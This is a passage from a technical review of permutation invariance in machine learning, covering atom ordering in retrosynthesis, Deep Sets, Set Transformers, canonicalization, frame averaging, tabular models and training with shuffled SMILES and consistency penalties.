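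Seong and colleagues report that this works better than fully random permutation, but give no figure for the difference. The likely reason is that MaskGXT receives each atom's place in the sorted list and predicts the atoms place by place. Sorting makes it clearer which atom belongs in which place, and a full shuffle would remove this benefit.

MaskGXT's overall results don't settle the question. On a test that includes compositions with several known structures, it recovered 79.06% of the structures, compared with 70.87% for the best competing model. But the model from *Multimodal Crystal Flow*, which uses the same sorting and shuffling, scored only 70.70%, so most of MaskGXT's lead must come from something else. One contributor is a sampling method that spreads its guesses over different crystal symmetries. Without it, MaskGXT's score fell to 75.50%.

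### Matching the order of inputs and outputs

In retrosynthesis, most of the product's atoms and bonds also appear in the reactants, so a model has to copy much of its input. Root-aligned SMILES, a method from 2022, makes this easier by starting the product and reactant strings from the same atom. Suppose the product is ethyl acetate, made from acetic acid and ethanol. If the product is written as CCOC(C)=O and the reactants as CC(=O)O.CCO, the model has to rearrange the string. With aligned strings, CC(=O)OCC becomes CC(=O)O.OCC, and the model only has to insert a dot and an oxygen.

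On USPTO-50K, alignment reduces the average number of single-token edits between product and reactants from 17.9 to 14.1. When each reaction appears in 20 random versions, the average is 30.2 without alignment and still 14.1 with it. The atom mapping identifies the matching atoms for the training strings, but the strings contain no map numbers. For a new product, the user can start the string from any atom.

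Graph models have no starting atom to align, and full permutation symmetry makes copying harder for them. *Equivariant Denoisers Cannot Copy Graphs* (Laabid, Rissanen and colleagues, 2025) shows this for diffusion models, which turn noise into an object in many small steps. At each step, a network called a denoiser predicts the finished object. In the paper's retrosynthesis model, the denoiser receives the product and a set of blank atoms that must become the reactants.

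Swapping two blank atoms doesn't change the input, so the output must stay the same. But equivariance requires the predictions for the two atoms to swap places. Both conditions hold only if the two predictions are identical, so all blank atoms must get the same prediction.

Laabid and colleagues prove that a denoiser copying a graph can, at best, start by predicting the overall frequencies of atoms and bonds in that graph. For ethanol, it predicts that each blank atom is carbon with probability 2/3 and oxygen with probability 1/3. Drawing the three atoms independently gives two carbons and one oxygen only 4/9 of the time, and the bonds must also be right. Random draws gradually make the atoms differ, so later steps can correct some errors, but this is slow.

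Their solution is to tell the denoiser which blank atom corresponds to which product atom. Let X be the partly generated reactants, Y the product and M the mapping between them. For any reorderings R of the reactants and Q of the product, the denoiser D then has to satisfy

D(RX, QY, RMQᵀ) = R D(X, Y, M).

Reordering the atoms on either side still only reorders the output, as long as the mapping keeps the same atoms paired. On USPTO-50K, the version without a mapping reached 4.1% top-1 accuracy. Giving matched atoms the same positional encoding raised this to 49.0%, and adding a direct connection from the product to the output raised it to 54.7%. Matched encodings made of random noise also worked, which suggests that the pairing matters more than the information the encodings carry about the graph.

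This differs from the leak in USPTO-50K, even though the mapping comes from known reactions, because the blank atoms are all alike at the start and the user can pair them arbitrarily with the atoms of a new product. Laabid and colleagues prove that a different pairing changes only the order in which the reactant atoms appear. The model also relies on the mapping for handedness. *Alignment is Key for Applying Diffusion Models to Retrosynthesis* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes copying the handedness marks from the product to the reactants instead of predicting them.

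### Which orders a model may use

A model may use an order if its user can compute that order from what is known at prediction time. The original atom numbers in USPTO-50K fail this test, while a canonical order computed after deleting them passes. PubChem's order passes only for users who have the commercial toolkit that produces it.

The rule also permits an order based on a prediction, such as Wang and colleagues' reaction-centre order. The relevant accuracy is then the one measured with the predicted centre, which is lower than the accuracy with the true centre.

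The output's order can depend on the answer during training, as long as the input doesn't reveal it later. The published version of *UAlign* notes that telling a model where each product atom appears in the reactants' string would leak the label. Instead, it gives the model an order of the product atoms and trains it to write the reactant atoms in a corresponding order. MaskGXT is trained on atoms sorted by Wyckoff position, which is unknown for a new crystal. At prediction time, it receives only the elements in order of electronegativity and must predict the Wyckoff positions.

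## Building the model so that order cannot matter

When the order of some elements is arbitrary, the surest way to stop a model from using it as a shortcut is to build the model so that its output cannot depend on that order. Designers can use only operations that ignore order, put every input into a standard order before an ordinary model processes it, or run an ordinary model on many orders and average the results. Each method guarantees invariance before training starts, provided the averaging covers every possible order, whereas training on randomly reordered examples only encourages it.

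### Adding up the elements

The simplest design processes each element separately and adds up the results. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, write this as

f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)),

where the sum runs over all elements x of the set X. The same network φ turns each element into a vector, and a second network ρ turns the sum of these vectors into the answer. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the answer doesn't either.

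With a suitable φ, the sum preserves all the information about the inputs except their order. Take the numbers 2 and 5, and let φ(x) be the pair (x, x²). The sum is (7, 29). The product of the two numbers must be (7² − 29)/2 = 10, and only 2 and 5 have the sum 7 and the product 10. ρ can therefore compute the larger number, the difference or anything else that doesn't depend on which number came first. In general, a summed vector with N entries can represent any continuous invariant function of N numbers, as *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) sets out.

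Zaheer and colleagues proved that every invariant function has this form if the elements come from a countable collection, such as the integers or the words of a language. For real numbers, they could prove it only for sets of a fixed size. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) gives an approximate version for fixed-size sets of vectors, in which the formula can come as close as desired to any continuous invariant function.

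These theorems guarantee that a suitable φ and ρ exist, but training may not find them. *Janossy Pooling* (Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2018) trained models to predict the range of five integers, the largest minus the smallest. A Deep Sets model was right 4% of the time when ρ was a single linear layer, and 97% of the time when ρ had a hidden layer of 100 units. The sum had kept the necessary information, but ρ had to make all the comparisons between the numbers.

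Deep Sets does best when the task resembles a sum. Zaheer and colleagues trained models to add up at most 10 digits and tested them on up to 100. Deep Sets performed much better on the longer lists than two kinds of recurrent network. When the digits were handwritten images, it got about 60% of the 50-digit sums right, which is what a 1% error rate per digit would produce.

For tasks with one output per element, Deep Sets also identifies which standard network layers are equivariant. A layer that turns M numbers into M numbers normally has an M × M matrix of weights. It is equivariant exactly when all the weights on the diagonal share one value and all the weights off it share another. For ten elements, this leaves 2 weights to learn instead of 100, and each output combines the element's own value with the total of all the values.

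### Attention without positions

Self-attention lets a model compare elements before it adds them up. As explained in the first section, attention without positional encodings or a causal mask is equivariant, meaning that reordering the elements only reorders their outputs. Adding up the outputs therefore gives an invariant result.

Adding up the outputs does not remove the effect of order if the model uses a causal mask, because each atom's output then depends on which atoms come before it. For example, if each atom's vector is just its atomic number, 6 for carbon and 8 for oxygen, and all attention weights are equal, then without a mask every atom in ethanol gets the average of 6, 6 and 8, about 6.67, and the three outputs add up to 20 in any order. With a causal mask, CCO gives 6, 6 and 6.67, a total of 18.67, while OCC gives 8, 7 and 6.67, a total of 21.67.

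*Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) builds a complete model from unmasked attention without positional encodings. The model ends with another attention step instead of the plain sum, and a learned vector in that step determines how much weight each element gets. Lee and colleagues prove that the model is invariant and can approximate any invariant function.

This flexible last step helps when a few elements matter more than the rest. In finding the largest number in a set, the average error was 2.13 for a model that averaged the elements, 1.90 for one that summed them and 0.21 for the Set Transformer. A model that took the maximum at the end did slightly better, at 0.14, but its designer has to know in advance that the task needs the maximum.

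Full attention compares every pair of elements, so 1,000 elements require a million comparisons per layer. Lee and colleagues reduce this with a small set of learned vectors called inducing points. The inducing points first gather information from all the elements, and the elements then gather it from the inducing points. With 20 inducing points, a layer needs 2 × 20 × 1,000 = 40,000 comparisons and is still equivariant, but the elements can exchange information only through those 20 vectors. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) describes the same shortcut in work on statistical inference from graphs.

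### Graph networks and Graph2SMILES

A message-passing graph network uses the bonds directly. In each round, the network adds up the vectors of each atom's neighbours and uses the total to update that atom's own vector. After one round, the vector for the middle carbon of ethanol contains information about both of its neighbours. After two rounds, the vector for the end carbon contains information about the oxygen. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours, so the network is equivariant, and adding up the atoms' vectors at the end makes it invariant.

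Such a network can fail to tell different graphs apart. Every atom has two carbon neighbours both in a ring of six carbons and in two separate rings of three. If the atoms carry no other information, every atom in both graphs gets the same vector in every round, and the two sums are equal. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (Puny, Atzmon and colleagues, 2021) tests this on all 11,117 connected graphs with eight nodes, which form about 62 million pairs. Three common message-passing networks with random weights failed to separate 4,755, 1,828 and 386 pairs. That is a tiny share, but all three failed on all 600 pairs in EXP, a collection of graphs chosen to be hard to distinguish.

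Graph2SMILES combines message passing with attention. Tu and Coley (2021), in *Permutation invariant graph-to-sequence model for template-free retrosynthesis and reaction prediction*, designed it to replace models that translate one SMILES string into another. It works as follows:

1. RDKit turns the input string into a graph whose atom and bond features don't depend on how the string was written.
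2. Four rounds of message passing give each atom a description of its surroundings. The messages travel along bonds in a given direction, and a message from atom u to atom v leaves out what u has just received from v, so that information doesn't bounce back and forth.
3. Attention layers compare all the atoms. Instead of positions in a list, they use the number of bonds on the shortest path between two atoms, grouped into ranges for long paths, with a separate value for atoms in different molecules.
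4. An autoregressive decoder writes the answer as a SMILES string, one token at a time, using attention over all the atoms.

In ethanol, the end carbon and the oxygen are two bonds apart whether the molecule is written as CCO, OCC or C(O)C, so the decoder receives the same set of atom vectors each time. The output still has an order, and Tu and Coley train the decoder to write canonical SMILES. An earlier model, GET, also used a graph network but joined its atom vectors to vectors from the SMILES string, so the combined vectors still depended on the order of the string.

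Compared with standard Transformers that translate strings, Graph2SMILES raised top-1 accuracy by 1.7 and 1.9 points on two datasets for predicting reaction products, and by 9.8 points on USPTO-50K. We can't credit all of these gains to invariance, because the encoder also receives the bonds directly and has a different design. But as long as the atom features exclude the atom-map numbers, the encoder does block the leak described earlier for USPTO-50K, because the atom order those numbers leave behind cannot affect it.

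### Sorting the input

Sorting allows designers to keep an ordinary model. A rule computes one canonical order for each object, and the model receives the object only in that order. The output is then invariant, and computing it requires one sort and one run of the model. This works only if the rule gives the same result for every stored order of the object, and ties can prevent that.

Suppose the rule sorts ethanol's atoms by element. Oxygen goes last, but the two carbons tie. Many sorting programs leave tied items in the order they arrived in, so the end carbon comes first for some inputs and the middle carbon for others, and the model's input still depends on the stored order. Breaking ties by number of neighbours fixes this for ethanol. In propane, the two end carbons still tie, but they are interchangeable, so both orders give the same molecular graph. If the data includes three-dimensional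 coordinates, these two carbons may need a further criterion because their positions differ.

A tiny change in the input can also flip the order. Suppose a rule sorts the points (0.99, 5) and (1.01, 0) by their first coordinate. If the first point moves right by 0.03, it becomes (1.02, 5) and drops to second place. The height of the first point the model receives then jumps from 5 to 0, and the prediction may jump too. This is a serious defect when the model predicts an energy that should vary smoothly as atoms move.

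*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that any rule for putting two or more points in a canonical order must have such jumps somewhere if the points lie in two or more dimensions. To see why, suppose two points circle each other for half a turn, until each is where the other began. If the order never jumps, each point keeps its place in the list, so the list of positions ends up reversed. But the two occupied positions are the same as at the start, so a canonical order must give the original list. Single numbers don't have this problem, because they can't change places on a line without meeting, and sorting them is continuous.

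A model given sorted input can also still use position. In canonical SMILES, ethanol is CCO and propanol is CCCO, so the extra carbon moves the oxygen from third place to fourth. A model that has learned to look for oxygen in third place is invariant, because it always receives ethanol as CCO, but its rule fails on propanol. Switching to a toolkit with a different canonical order could also break the rule.

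The choice of order also affects how easily a model learns. Murphy and colleagues give the example of number pairs sorted by the first number when the answer depends on the order of the second. They also cite a graph study in which a canonical order based on node importance gave lower accuracy than a random one.

### LexiCan and GraphSOS

LexiCan, which Sanchez, Mihajlovic and colleagues (2026) present in *Lexican*, shows how much care a canonical order for molecules takes. It also has to choose a standard orientation, because a molecule's coordinates change when it rotates:

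1. Centre the molecule and pick the atom farthest from the centre. If several are equally far, keep those of the rarest element.
2. Rotate the molecule to put this atom on the vertical axis.
3. Looking down the axis, go around the other atoms by angle. Record each one's element, height and distance from the axis, and the angle to the next atom.
4. This record is a circle without a beginning, so try every starting point and keep the reading that comes first in dictionary order. Turn the molecule so that the starting atom points in a fixed direction.
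5. List the atoms by element, rarest first, and then by coordinates.

If several atoms qualify in the first step, LexiCan repeats the remaining steps for each one and keeps the result that comes first in dictionary order. It can treat two lengths as tied if they differ by less than a thousandth of the molecule's radius. A larger tolerance makes the result more stable under small movements, but it makes the invariance less exact and adds ties to check.

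Sanchez and colleagues tested LexiCan on 188,249 symmetric molecules by comparing the canonical forms of rotated copies. All the copies agreed to within 0.1 ångström, while an earlier method, ASUN, failed in 43.8% of cases. LexiCan takes about 0.36 milliseconds per molecule on QM9, so it uses little compute compared with most models.

The jumps remain, as the theorem requires. With perturbations of size 10⁻⁸, the researchers saw no jumps in 64,000 trials, but the rate was 9% at 10⁻⁴ and 52% at 10⁻². They measured jumps with the earth mover's distance, which compares two clouds of points while ignoring their order. Their tests can therefore detect a flipped orientation, but not two atoms changing places in the list.

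LexiCan also helped an ordinary Transformer predict a property of QM9 molecules. On randomly rotated and reordered test molecules, the Transformer's average error was 0.40 with LexiCan and 0.81 when trained on the unmodified dataset. LexiCan fixes both order and orientation, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from order.

*GraphSOS* (Chu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) learns to choose an order instead of computing one by a fixed rule. The team gave language models graphs as lists of nodes and edges and shuffled the lists. Scores ranged from good to close to guessing, and larger models were not clearly steadier. GraphSOS therefore generates ten random orders of each graph's lists, and a selector built on the small language model BERT compares each version with the user's question and picks one. During training, the main language model stays fixed while the selector learns which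 choices lead to correct answers.

The selector raised accuracy on all six datasets. Accuracy rose from 83.3% to 89.6% on questions about a network of films, and from 68.5% to 70.5% on classifying papers in the Cora citation network. The scores also varied less between shuffles. But GraphSOS isn't invariant, because a second run draws ten different candidates and may pick a different order. Scoring every possible order would remove the dependence on which candidates are drawn, but the computation required would grow with n!.

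### Averaging over orders

Any model f becomes invariant if its user runs it on every order and averages the outputs. Murphy and colleagues call this Janossy pooling:

f̄(x) = (1/n!) Σ f(Px), summed over all permutations P.

Starting from OCC instead of CCO only changes which of ethanol's six orders comes first in the sum. The method is practical for ethanol, but ten elements need 3,628,800 runs. At a thousandth of a second per run, a single prediction would take about an hour.

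A less computationally demanding version applies f to every ordered selection of k elements and averages the results. This takes n!/(n − k)! runs of f, which for ten elements means 10 runs for single elements, 90 for pairs and 720 for triples. The average is still exactly invariant to order. Setting k = 1 and applying a network ρ to the average gives the Deep Sets design. A larger k lets the model represent strictly more functions before ρ is applied.

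Murphy and colleagues compared pooling over single elements, pairs and triples by training models to predict the variance of ten integers, which can be computed from the squared differences between pairs. When ρ, the function applied after pooling, was linear, the typical error was 119 with single elements and 4.4 with pairs. Triples can represent everything that pairs can, yet their error was 9.0. When ρ had a hidden layer, single elements did best, with an error of 2.0. More expressive pooling can therefore be harder to train, and a more expressive ρ can make it unnecessary.

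The remaining option is to average over a random sample of orders. Murphy and colleagues tested a recurrent network trained on random orders. Its error on the same task was 0.42 with one order per test example and 0.40 when they averaged over 20. On a network of interacting proteins, accuracy improved when they sampled three orders instead of one, and the benefit levelled off by seven. Sampling takes little compute, but the output still varies a little from one sample to the next.

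### Averaging over a few well-chosen orders

Frame averaging keeps exact invariance without running the model on all n! orders. For each input, a rule selects a set of orders, called a frame, and the model's outputs are averaged over that set. The rule must produce the same arrangements however the input was stored. For example, sorting ethanol's atoms by element leaves two arrangements, one for each order of the two carbons. Every stored version of ethanol leads to these same two, so averaging over both is exactly invariant and takes two runs instead of six. A canonical order is a frame with one member, and Janossy pooling uses the largest possible frame. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also treats frames and canonical forms as one family of methods.

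For graphs, Puny and colleagues sort the nodes by numbers derived from the Laplacian, a matrix computed from the edges. Nodes with the same numbers tie, and the frame contains every way of breaking the ties, so it can be huge when the graph is highly symmetric. If ten identical nodes are all joined to each other, they all tie and the frame contains all 3,628,800 orders. But every order produces the same matrix, so one run of the model gives the exact average. In general, the number of runs needed is the size of the frame divided by the number of automorphisms, which are the reorderings that leave the graph unchanged. When listing the distinct arrangements is too hard, the user can sample from the frame and accept a small error.

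Sampling from a frame can work much better than sampling from all orders, because the frame leaves fewer distinct versions of each graph to learn. Puny and colleagues trained two networks to sort the EXP graphs into two classes, using one sampled order at a time. Both networks stayed at chance accuracy (50%) when they drew from all orders and reached 100% when they drew from the frame.

Frames can make a model's output jump, as sorting can, because a small movement of the points can create or break a tie and so change the frame. Dym and colleagues prove that for distinct points in two or more dimensions, the only ordinary frame that always keeps a continuous model continuous is the full set of n! orders. They instead give each order a weight that changes smoothly with the input, so that an order can fade out gradually. For n distinct points in d dimensions, (n − 1)d weighted orders are enough,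 so ten atoms in three-dimensional space need at most 27 runs of the model.

### Removing positions from tabular models

Designers can sometimes make a model invariant after training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines Transformers that classify the rows of a new table without further training. The user supplies some rows with known classes, and the model predicts the classes of the others. The answer shouldn't change if the user reorders the known rows or the columns, or renumbers the classes.

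The order of the rows does not affect any of the models that Biloš and colleagues studied, but the numbering of the classes affects all of them. Only Mitra is also unaffected by the order of the columns, because it treats every column alike and has no positional encodings. In the other models, the researchers switched off the parts that make column order matter. They set a matrix of positional weights to zero in TabPFNv2 and removed a rotary encoding from TabICL. The rotary encoding rotates each column's vectors by an angle that depends on the column's position.

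| Model | Column orders it ignores after the edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Swaps within fixed pairs of columns, and any order of the pairs | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| TabICLv2 | Circular shifts, such as ABCD to BCDA | 86.4% | 86.2% |
| TabICLv1 | All | 85.1% | 69.7% |
| Mitra (no edit needed) | All | 86.0% | – |

These accuracies, averaged over 49 datasets, support a narrower conclusion than the paper's summary, which describes the edits as giving exact column invariance with no loss of accuracy. With ten columns, the edited TabPFNv2 should give the same output for 5! × 2⁵ = 3,840 of the 3,628,800 possible column orders, and the edited TabICLv2 for only 10. Even this partial invariance held in only six of nine synthetic checks on TabPFNv2. TabICLv1 became fully invariant, but its accuracy fell by 15.4 points.

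The remaining dependence on column order can matter. Before the edits, the median gap between the best and worst column orders was 2.7 points for TabPFNv2 and 1.5 for TabICLv2, and TabPFNv2's gap reached 8 points on one dataset. Mitra's invariance isn't perfect in practice, because adding numbers in a different order rounds them differently, but its predicted classes agreed in at least 99.5% of cases.

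For the classes, Biloš and colleagues left the models unchanged. They ran each model once per class to predict whether a row belongs to that class, then chose the class with the highest score. This made the predictions fully independent of how the classes were numbered without reducing accuracy, but a task with ten classes takes ten runs.

They also trained four versions of TabICLv1 from scratch. Accuracy was 82.9% for the original design, 82.1% without the rotary encoding, 82.6% with an output that ignores class numbering, and 80.3% with both changes. Removing the rotary encoding before training lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 15.4 points when it was removed after training.

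### When different rows collapse together

TabICLv1 lost so much because the rotary encoding had helped it distinguish columns. In the balance-scale dataset, for example, four columns give the weight and distance on the left side of a scale and the weight and distance on the right, each from 1 to 5. For the row 5, 1, 2, 2, the scale tips left, because 5 × 1 is more than 2 × 2. For the row 2, 2, 5, 1, it tips right. Both rows contain the same numbers, and all four columns have the same distribution. A model that summarises each row without any way of identifying the columns therefore gives both rows the same summary, a problem called representation collapse.

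Biloš and colleagues calculate the loss of accuracy for a toy table with three columns of zeros and ones, in which the class equals the first column. A model given only the number of ones in a row can classify at most 6 of the 8 possible rows correctly. For example, 100, 010 and 001 must all get the same prediction, and the best choice is class 0, which is wrong for 100.

On balance-scale, TabICLv1's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 49.3% without its rotary encoding. The newer models also process columns in small groups, which preserves some information about which value came from which column. Removing only the positional signal changed their accuracy by at most 0.1 points in this stress test. When the researchers also disabled the grouping, TabICLv2's accuracy fell by 50 points on a harder table with 12 columns, and it did no better than always guessing the most common class. TabPFNv2's accuracy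 fell by 7 to 12 points.

Mitra has neither safeguard, yet it scored 96% on balance-scale and 97% on the harder table, matching the intact TabPFNv2. Ignoring column order therefore does not cause collapse. Reordering the columns rearranges every row in the same way, so a model can still recognise a column by how its values relate to the known classes. Collapse happens when the model compresses each row before it has used that relation. Biloš and colleagues suggest that Mitra avoids this because it receives the class labels from the first layer and never compresses a row into a single vector.

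### The methods compared

The costs below are for one prediction on n elements. "Exact" leaves rounding errors aside.

| Method | Exact? | Cost | Information lost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | Yes | n runs of a small network | None in principle | Comparisons between elements are hard to learn |
| Attention without positions or mask | Yes | n² comparisons per layer, fewer with inducing points | None in principle | Identical elements always get identical outputs |
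| Message-passing graph network | Yes | One message per bond and direction in each round | Some differences between graphs | Two different graphs get the same output |
| Canonical order | Yes, if tie-breaking ignores the stored order | One sort and one run | None | Jumps near ties; position remains usable as a shortcut |
| Learned choice among ten random orders | No | Ten short encodings and one run | None | A new draw of candidates changes the answer |
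| Average over all orders | Yes | n! runs | None | Too slow beyond a few elements |
| Average over selections of k elements | Yes | n!/(n − k)! runs | Relations among more than k elements, unless ρ recovers them | Larger k can be harder to train |
| Average over sampled orders | No | One run per sampled order | None | Output varies between samples |
| Frame averaging | Yes, over the whole frame | One run per distinct arrangement | None | Many ties make it slow; small movements cause jumps |
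| Removing positions from a trained tabular model | Often only for some column orders | No extra runs | Which column is which, if columns look alike | Different rows collapse together |

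## Training on random orders and penalising disagreement

A model can also learn to ignore order without changing its architecture. Random reordering shuffles the elements of each training example every time it is used, so a rule based on the stored order stops working. A consistency penalty is a loss term that grows when the model gives different outputs for different orders of the same object. Both methods work with any model that accepts a list or a string, including pretrained language models, but neither guarantees invariance as the designs in the previous section do.

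### How to shuffle the training data

Random reordering takes four steps:

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets.
2. Each time an example comes up in training, draw a new permutation of its elements.
3. Apply the permutation to everything that belongs to an element, such as features, coordinates and per-element labels, and renumber the bonds to match. Leave labels for the whole object, such as a molecule's energy, unchanged.
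4. Compute the loss and update the model as usual.

If a program shuffles the atoms but doesn't shuffle per-atom labels, such as forces, in the same way, it will run without an error message and train the model on wrong answers.

For a graph written as text, the program can shuffle both the nodes and the edges. Alternatively, it can renumber the nodes and then sort the edges again, as Herbst and colleagues did in their tests to isolate the effect of the numbering.

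The data has to be split before the copies are made, because otherwise copies of one molecule can land in both the training and the test set. Tetko, Karpov and colleagues (2020), in *State-of-the-Art Augmented NLP Transformer Models for Direct and Single-Step Retrosynthesis*, show how much this can inflate test accuracy. They wrote each reaction in ten ways, held back about a tenth of the strings and trained a Transformer on the rest. It reproduced the recorded reactants exactly for 98.9% of the held-back strings, because it had memorised the same reactions in other spellings. On new reactions, a Transformer trained on ten versions of each reaction was only 42.2% accurate.

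The random orders need to cover only those the model will receive in use, not all n! permutations. For SMILES strings, these are the orders that follow the bonds. The graph generator in *GraphVQ* (2026) lists nodes outwards from a starting node, and during training it randomly picks new starting nodes and new ways to break ties. The paper calls the result permutation-aware through augmentation, not invariant. *Same Graph, Different Likelihoods* (2026) also recommends random orders for graph generators, because generators trained on one fixed order give badly calibrated probabilities under other orders.

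### Why shuffling already penalises order dependence

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the stored order. Random reordering minimises the expected loss over orders,

E over examples (x, y) of E over permutations P of ℓ(f(Px), y),

where ℓ is the loss on one prediction. Each training step uses a single order, which gives an unbiased estimate of the inner average. A rule such as "atom 1 reacts" loses its advantage, because shuffling puts the reacting atom in every position equally often. In USPTO-50K, this removes the signal in the atom order, but a program must still delete the map numbers, since they would move with their atoms.

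If the loss is the squared error, the inner average splits into two parts. Let f̄ be the model's mean output over all orders of one object, and write f − y as (f̄ − y) + (f − f̄). After squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes because f − f̄ averages to zero, which leaves

E[(f − y)²] = (f̄ − y)² + Var(f).

Suppose the label is 1 and the model outputs 0.9 for half of the orders and 0.5 for the other half. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. The mean output is 0.7, so the first term is 0.3² = 0.09. Each output lies 0.2 from the mean, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04, and the two terms add up to 0.13.

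The first term is the error left after averaging the outputs over all orders. The second is the extra error from using a single random order. If the model moved both outputs to 0.7, its loss would fall from 0.13 to 0.09, although its average prediction would be no better. Random reordering therefore penalises disagreement between orders, even without an explicit term for it in the loss.

For classifiers trained on the negative logarithm of the probability of the right class, the loss does not split as neatly, but disagreement between orders still raises it. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 under two orders give an average loss of 0.399, while 0.7 under both gives 0.357.

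None of this forces the variance to zero. A model with limited capacity may keep some disagreement if removing it would raise the first term by more than it lowers the variance term. Training also covers few orders. In 100 epochs (passes through the data), a molecule with 20 heavy atoms appears in at most 100 of its 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and agreement on the rest depends on how well the model generalises.

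### SMILES enumeration

Chemists use random reordering under the name SMILES enumeration, which means training on many valid strings for each molecule. Bjerrum (2017), in *SMILES Enumeration as Data Augmentation for Neural Network Modeling of Molecules*, trained a recurrent network on SMILES strings to predict how strongly compounds inhibit an enzyme. Bjerrum's program renumbered each molecule's atoms at random and kept every distinct string this produced. Toluene, with seven heavy atoms, has seven such strings. Molecules in the dataset averaged about 130 strings each, so 602 training molecules became 79,143 training strings.

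The table gives R² on the 71 test molecules. This score is 1 for perfect predictions.

| Test input | Trained on canonical strings | Trained on enumerated strings |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical string | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Each enumerated string separately | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Average prediction over a molecule's strings | – | 0.68 |

The network trained on canonical strings failed on other spellings even of molecules in its training set. Its R² on those molecules fell from 0.78 to 0.25, so the failure came from the change in spelling rather than from unfamiliar chemistry.

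The variance identity shows how much disagreement remained after enumeration. The typical error was 0.55 for predictions from single strings and 0.52 for predictions averaged over a molecule's strings. Squaring these gives about 0.30 and 0.27, so roughly a tenth of the squared error came from differences between predictions for strings of the same molecule.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Bjerrum tuned both networks on the test set, so the scores are probably too high, as the paper acknowledges. The two networks also had different settings, and the one trained on enumerated strings received about 18,000 weight updates, compared with 3,000 for the other.

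Tetko and colleagues applied the idea to retrosynthesis on USPTO-50K, where both the input and the output are strings. A Transformer trained only on canonical strings reached 40.9% top-1 accuracy on canonical test products. Its accuracy fell to 23.3% when the team gave it five spellings of each test product, and to 18.4% when they gave it ten.

Adding one random spelling of each product to the training data raised accuracy on canonical test products to 43.7%, and adding more spellings did not raise it further. The gains were larger when the reactant strings varied too. With 80 versions of each reaction in training and 20 spellings of each test product, accuracy reached 52.3%.

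The researchers then shuffled the order of the reactants as well. A reaction of acetic acid and ethanol can appear as CC(=O)O.CCO or CCO.CC(=O)O, and the order of the two molecules doesn't change the reaction. Accuracy was 53.1% with 20 versions per reaction, and fell with more versions.

Some of the improvement came from testing rather than training. The method collects predictions for several spellings of each product and ranks reactants by how often they appear. The final model scored 48.5% with only the canonical string of each product, 53.3% with 20 strings and 53.6% with 100. About 5 of the 12.7 points gained over the first canonical model therefore came from this ranking. The final model also trained for longer and on reactions in both directions, so not all of the remaining gain is due to random spellings.

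### How many strings per molecule help

In infrared spectroscopy, chemists identify a molecule by the frequencies of light it absorbs. Mick, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Data Fusion and Contrastive Alignment for Unconstrained IR Molecular Structure Elucidation*, trained a Transformer to write a molecule's SMILES string from its spectrum. They first trained it on about 634,000 simulated spectra, then fine-tuned it on part of a set of 3,889 measured ones. They varied the number of extra SMILES strings per molecule in the fine-tuning data.

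Accuracy was much lower without extra strings. It peaked at six and began to fall at eight. Mick and colleagues also cite earlier work in which two extra strings per molecule raised top-1 accuracy by around 5% for a model that received the chemical formula along with the spectrum.

They suggest that the drop at eight strings may come from a second term in their loss, the contrastive loss. This term pulls the vector for a spectrum towards the vector for its own molecule and pushes it away from those of all other entries in the batch (the examples in one training step). If a batch contains two strings for one molecule, the loss pushes the spectrum away from a correct match.

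This probably explains only part of the drop. With k strings per molecule and random batches, the chance that two entries belong to the same molecule is roughly proportional to 1 − 1/k, which rises only about 5%, from 0.83 for six strings to 0.88 for eight. Overfitting may also contribute, since each pass through the enlarged data repeats every spectrum more often.

The best number ranged from six extra strings in this study to 20 versions per reaction in Tetko and colleagues' experiment with shuffled reactants. In both cases, accuracy fell beyond that point when the random orders also changed the string the model had to write. Tetko and colleagues suggest that too many random targets make it harder to learn the canonical spelling, which appeared only once for each reaction. When they replaced the canonical targets with random ones, accuracy dropped from 42.2% to 26.8%. Varying only the input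 caused no such drop in their experiments. For a task such as predicting an energy, using a new random order in each epoch removes the need to choose a number.

### Adding an explicit penalty

A consistency penalty makes the pressure towards agreement adjustable. The training loss becomes

task loss + λD,

where D measures how much the outputs for different orders of one object disagree, and the weight λ sets how much this matters.

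A simple choice is to run the model on two independently drawn orders, P and Q, and take D = ½(f(Px) − f(Qx))². Its expected value is Var(f). For the model with outputs of 0.9 and 0.5, the two draws give different outputs half of the time, and the difference is then 0.4. The average of D is ½ × ½ × 0.16 = 0.04, the same variance as before. If the task loss is the squared error over random orders, the total is

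(f̄ − y)² + (1 + λ)Var(f).

For squared error, the penalty only increases the weight of a term that training on random orders already includes in the loss. Computing the penalty takes at least two runs of the model per example, but it doesn't use the label y, so the model can also train on unlabelled objects.

Too large a weight makes training favour agreement over accuracy. A model that outputs 0.6 for every order has a loss of 0.4² = 0.16 whatever the weight. The model with outputs of 0.9 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.13 with λ = 0, but 0.09 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.17 with λ = 1. Training with λ = 1 would therefore favour the model that always outputs 0.6, although the other model's average output of 0.7 is closer to the label.

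A model can reduce the penalty to zero by giving every object the same output. If half of the labels are 0 and half are 1, a constant output of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Suppose the first model outputs 0.1 or 0.5 for an object with label 0, depending on the order, and 0.9 or 0.5 for an object with label 1. When λ is greater than 3, its loss exceeds 0.25, so a model that has learned nothing would have a lower loss. The safest way to choose λ is to measure both accuracy and disagreement on validation data.

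### SIRE: penalising swaps in recurrent networks

Comparing whole reordered lists is inefficient for a recurrent network, which updates its running summary, or state, one element at a time. Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and Globerson (2020), in *Regularizing Towards Permutation Invariance in Recurrent Models*, use this structure in a penalty called SIRE (subset-invariance regularisation):

1. Take some of the elements of a training sequence and run the network on them, which gives a state s.
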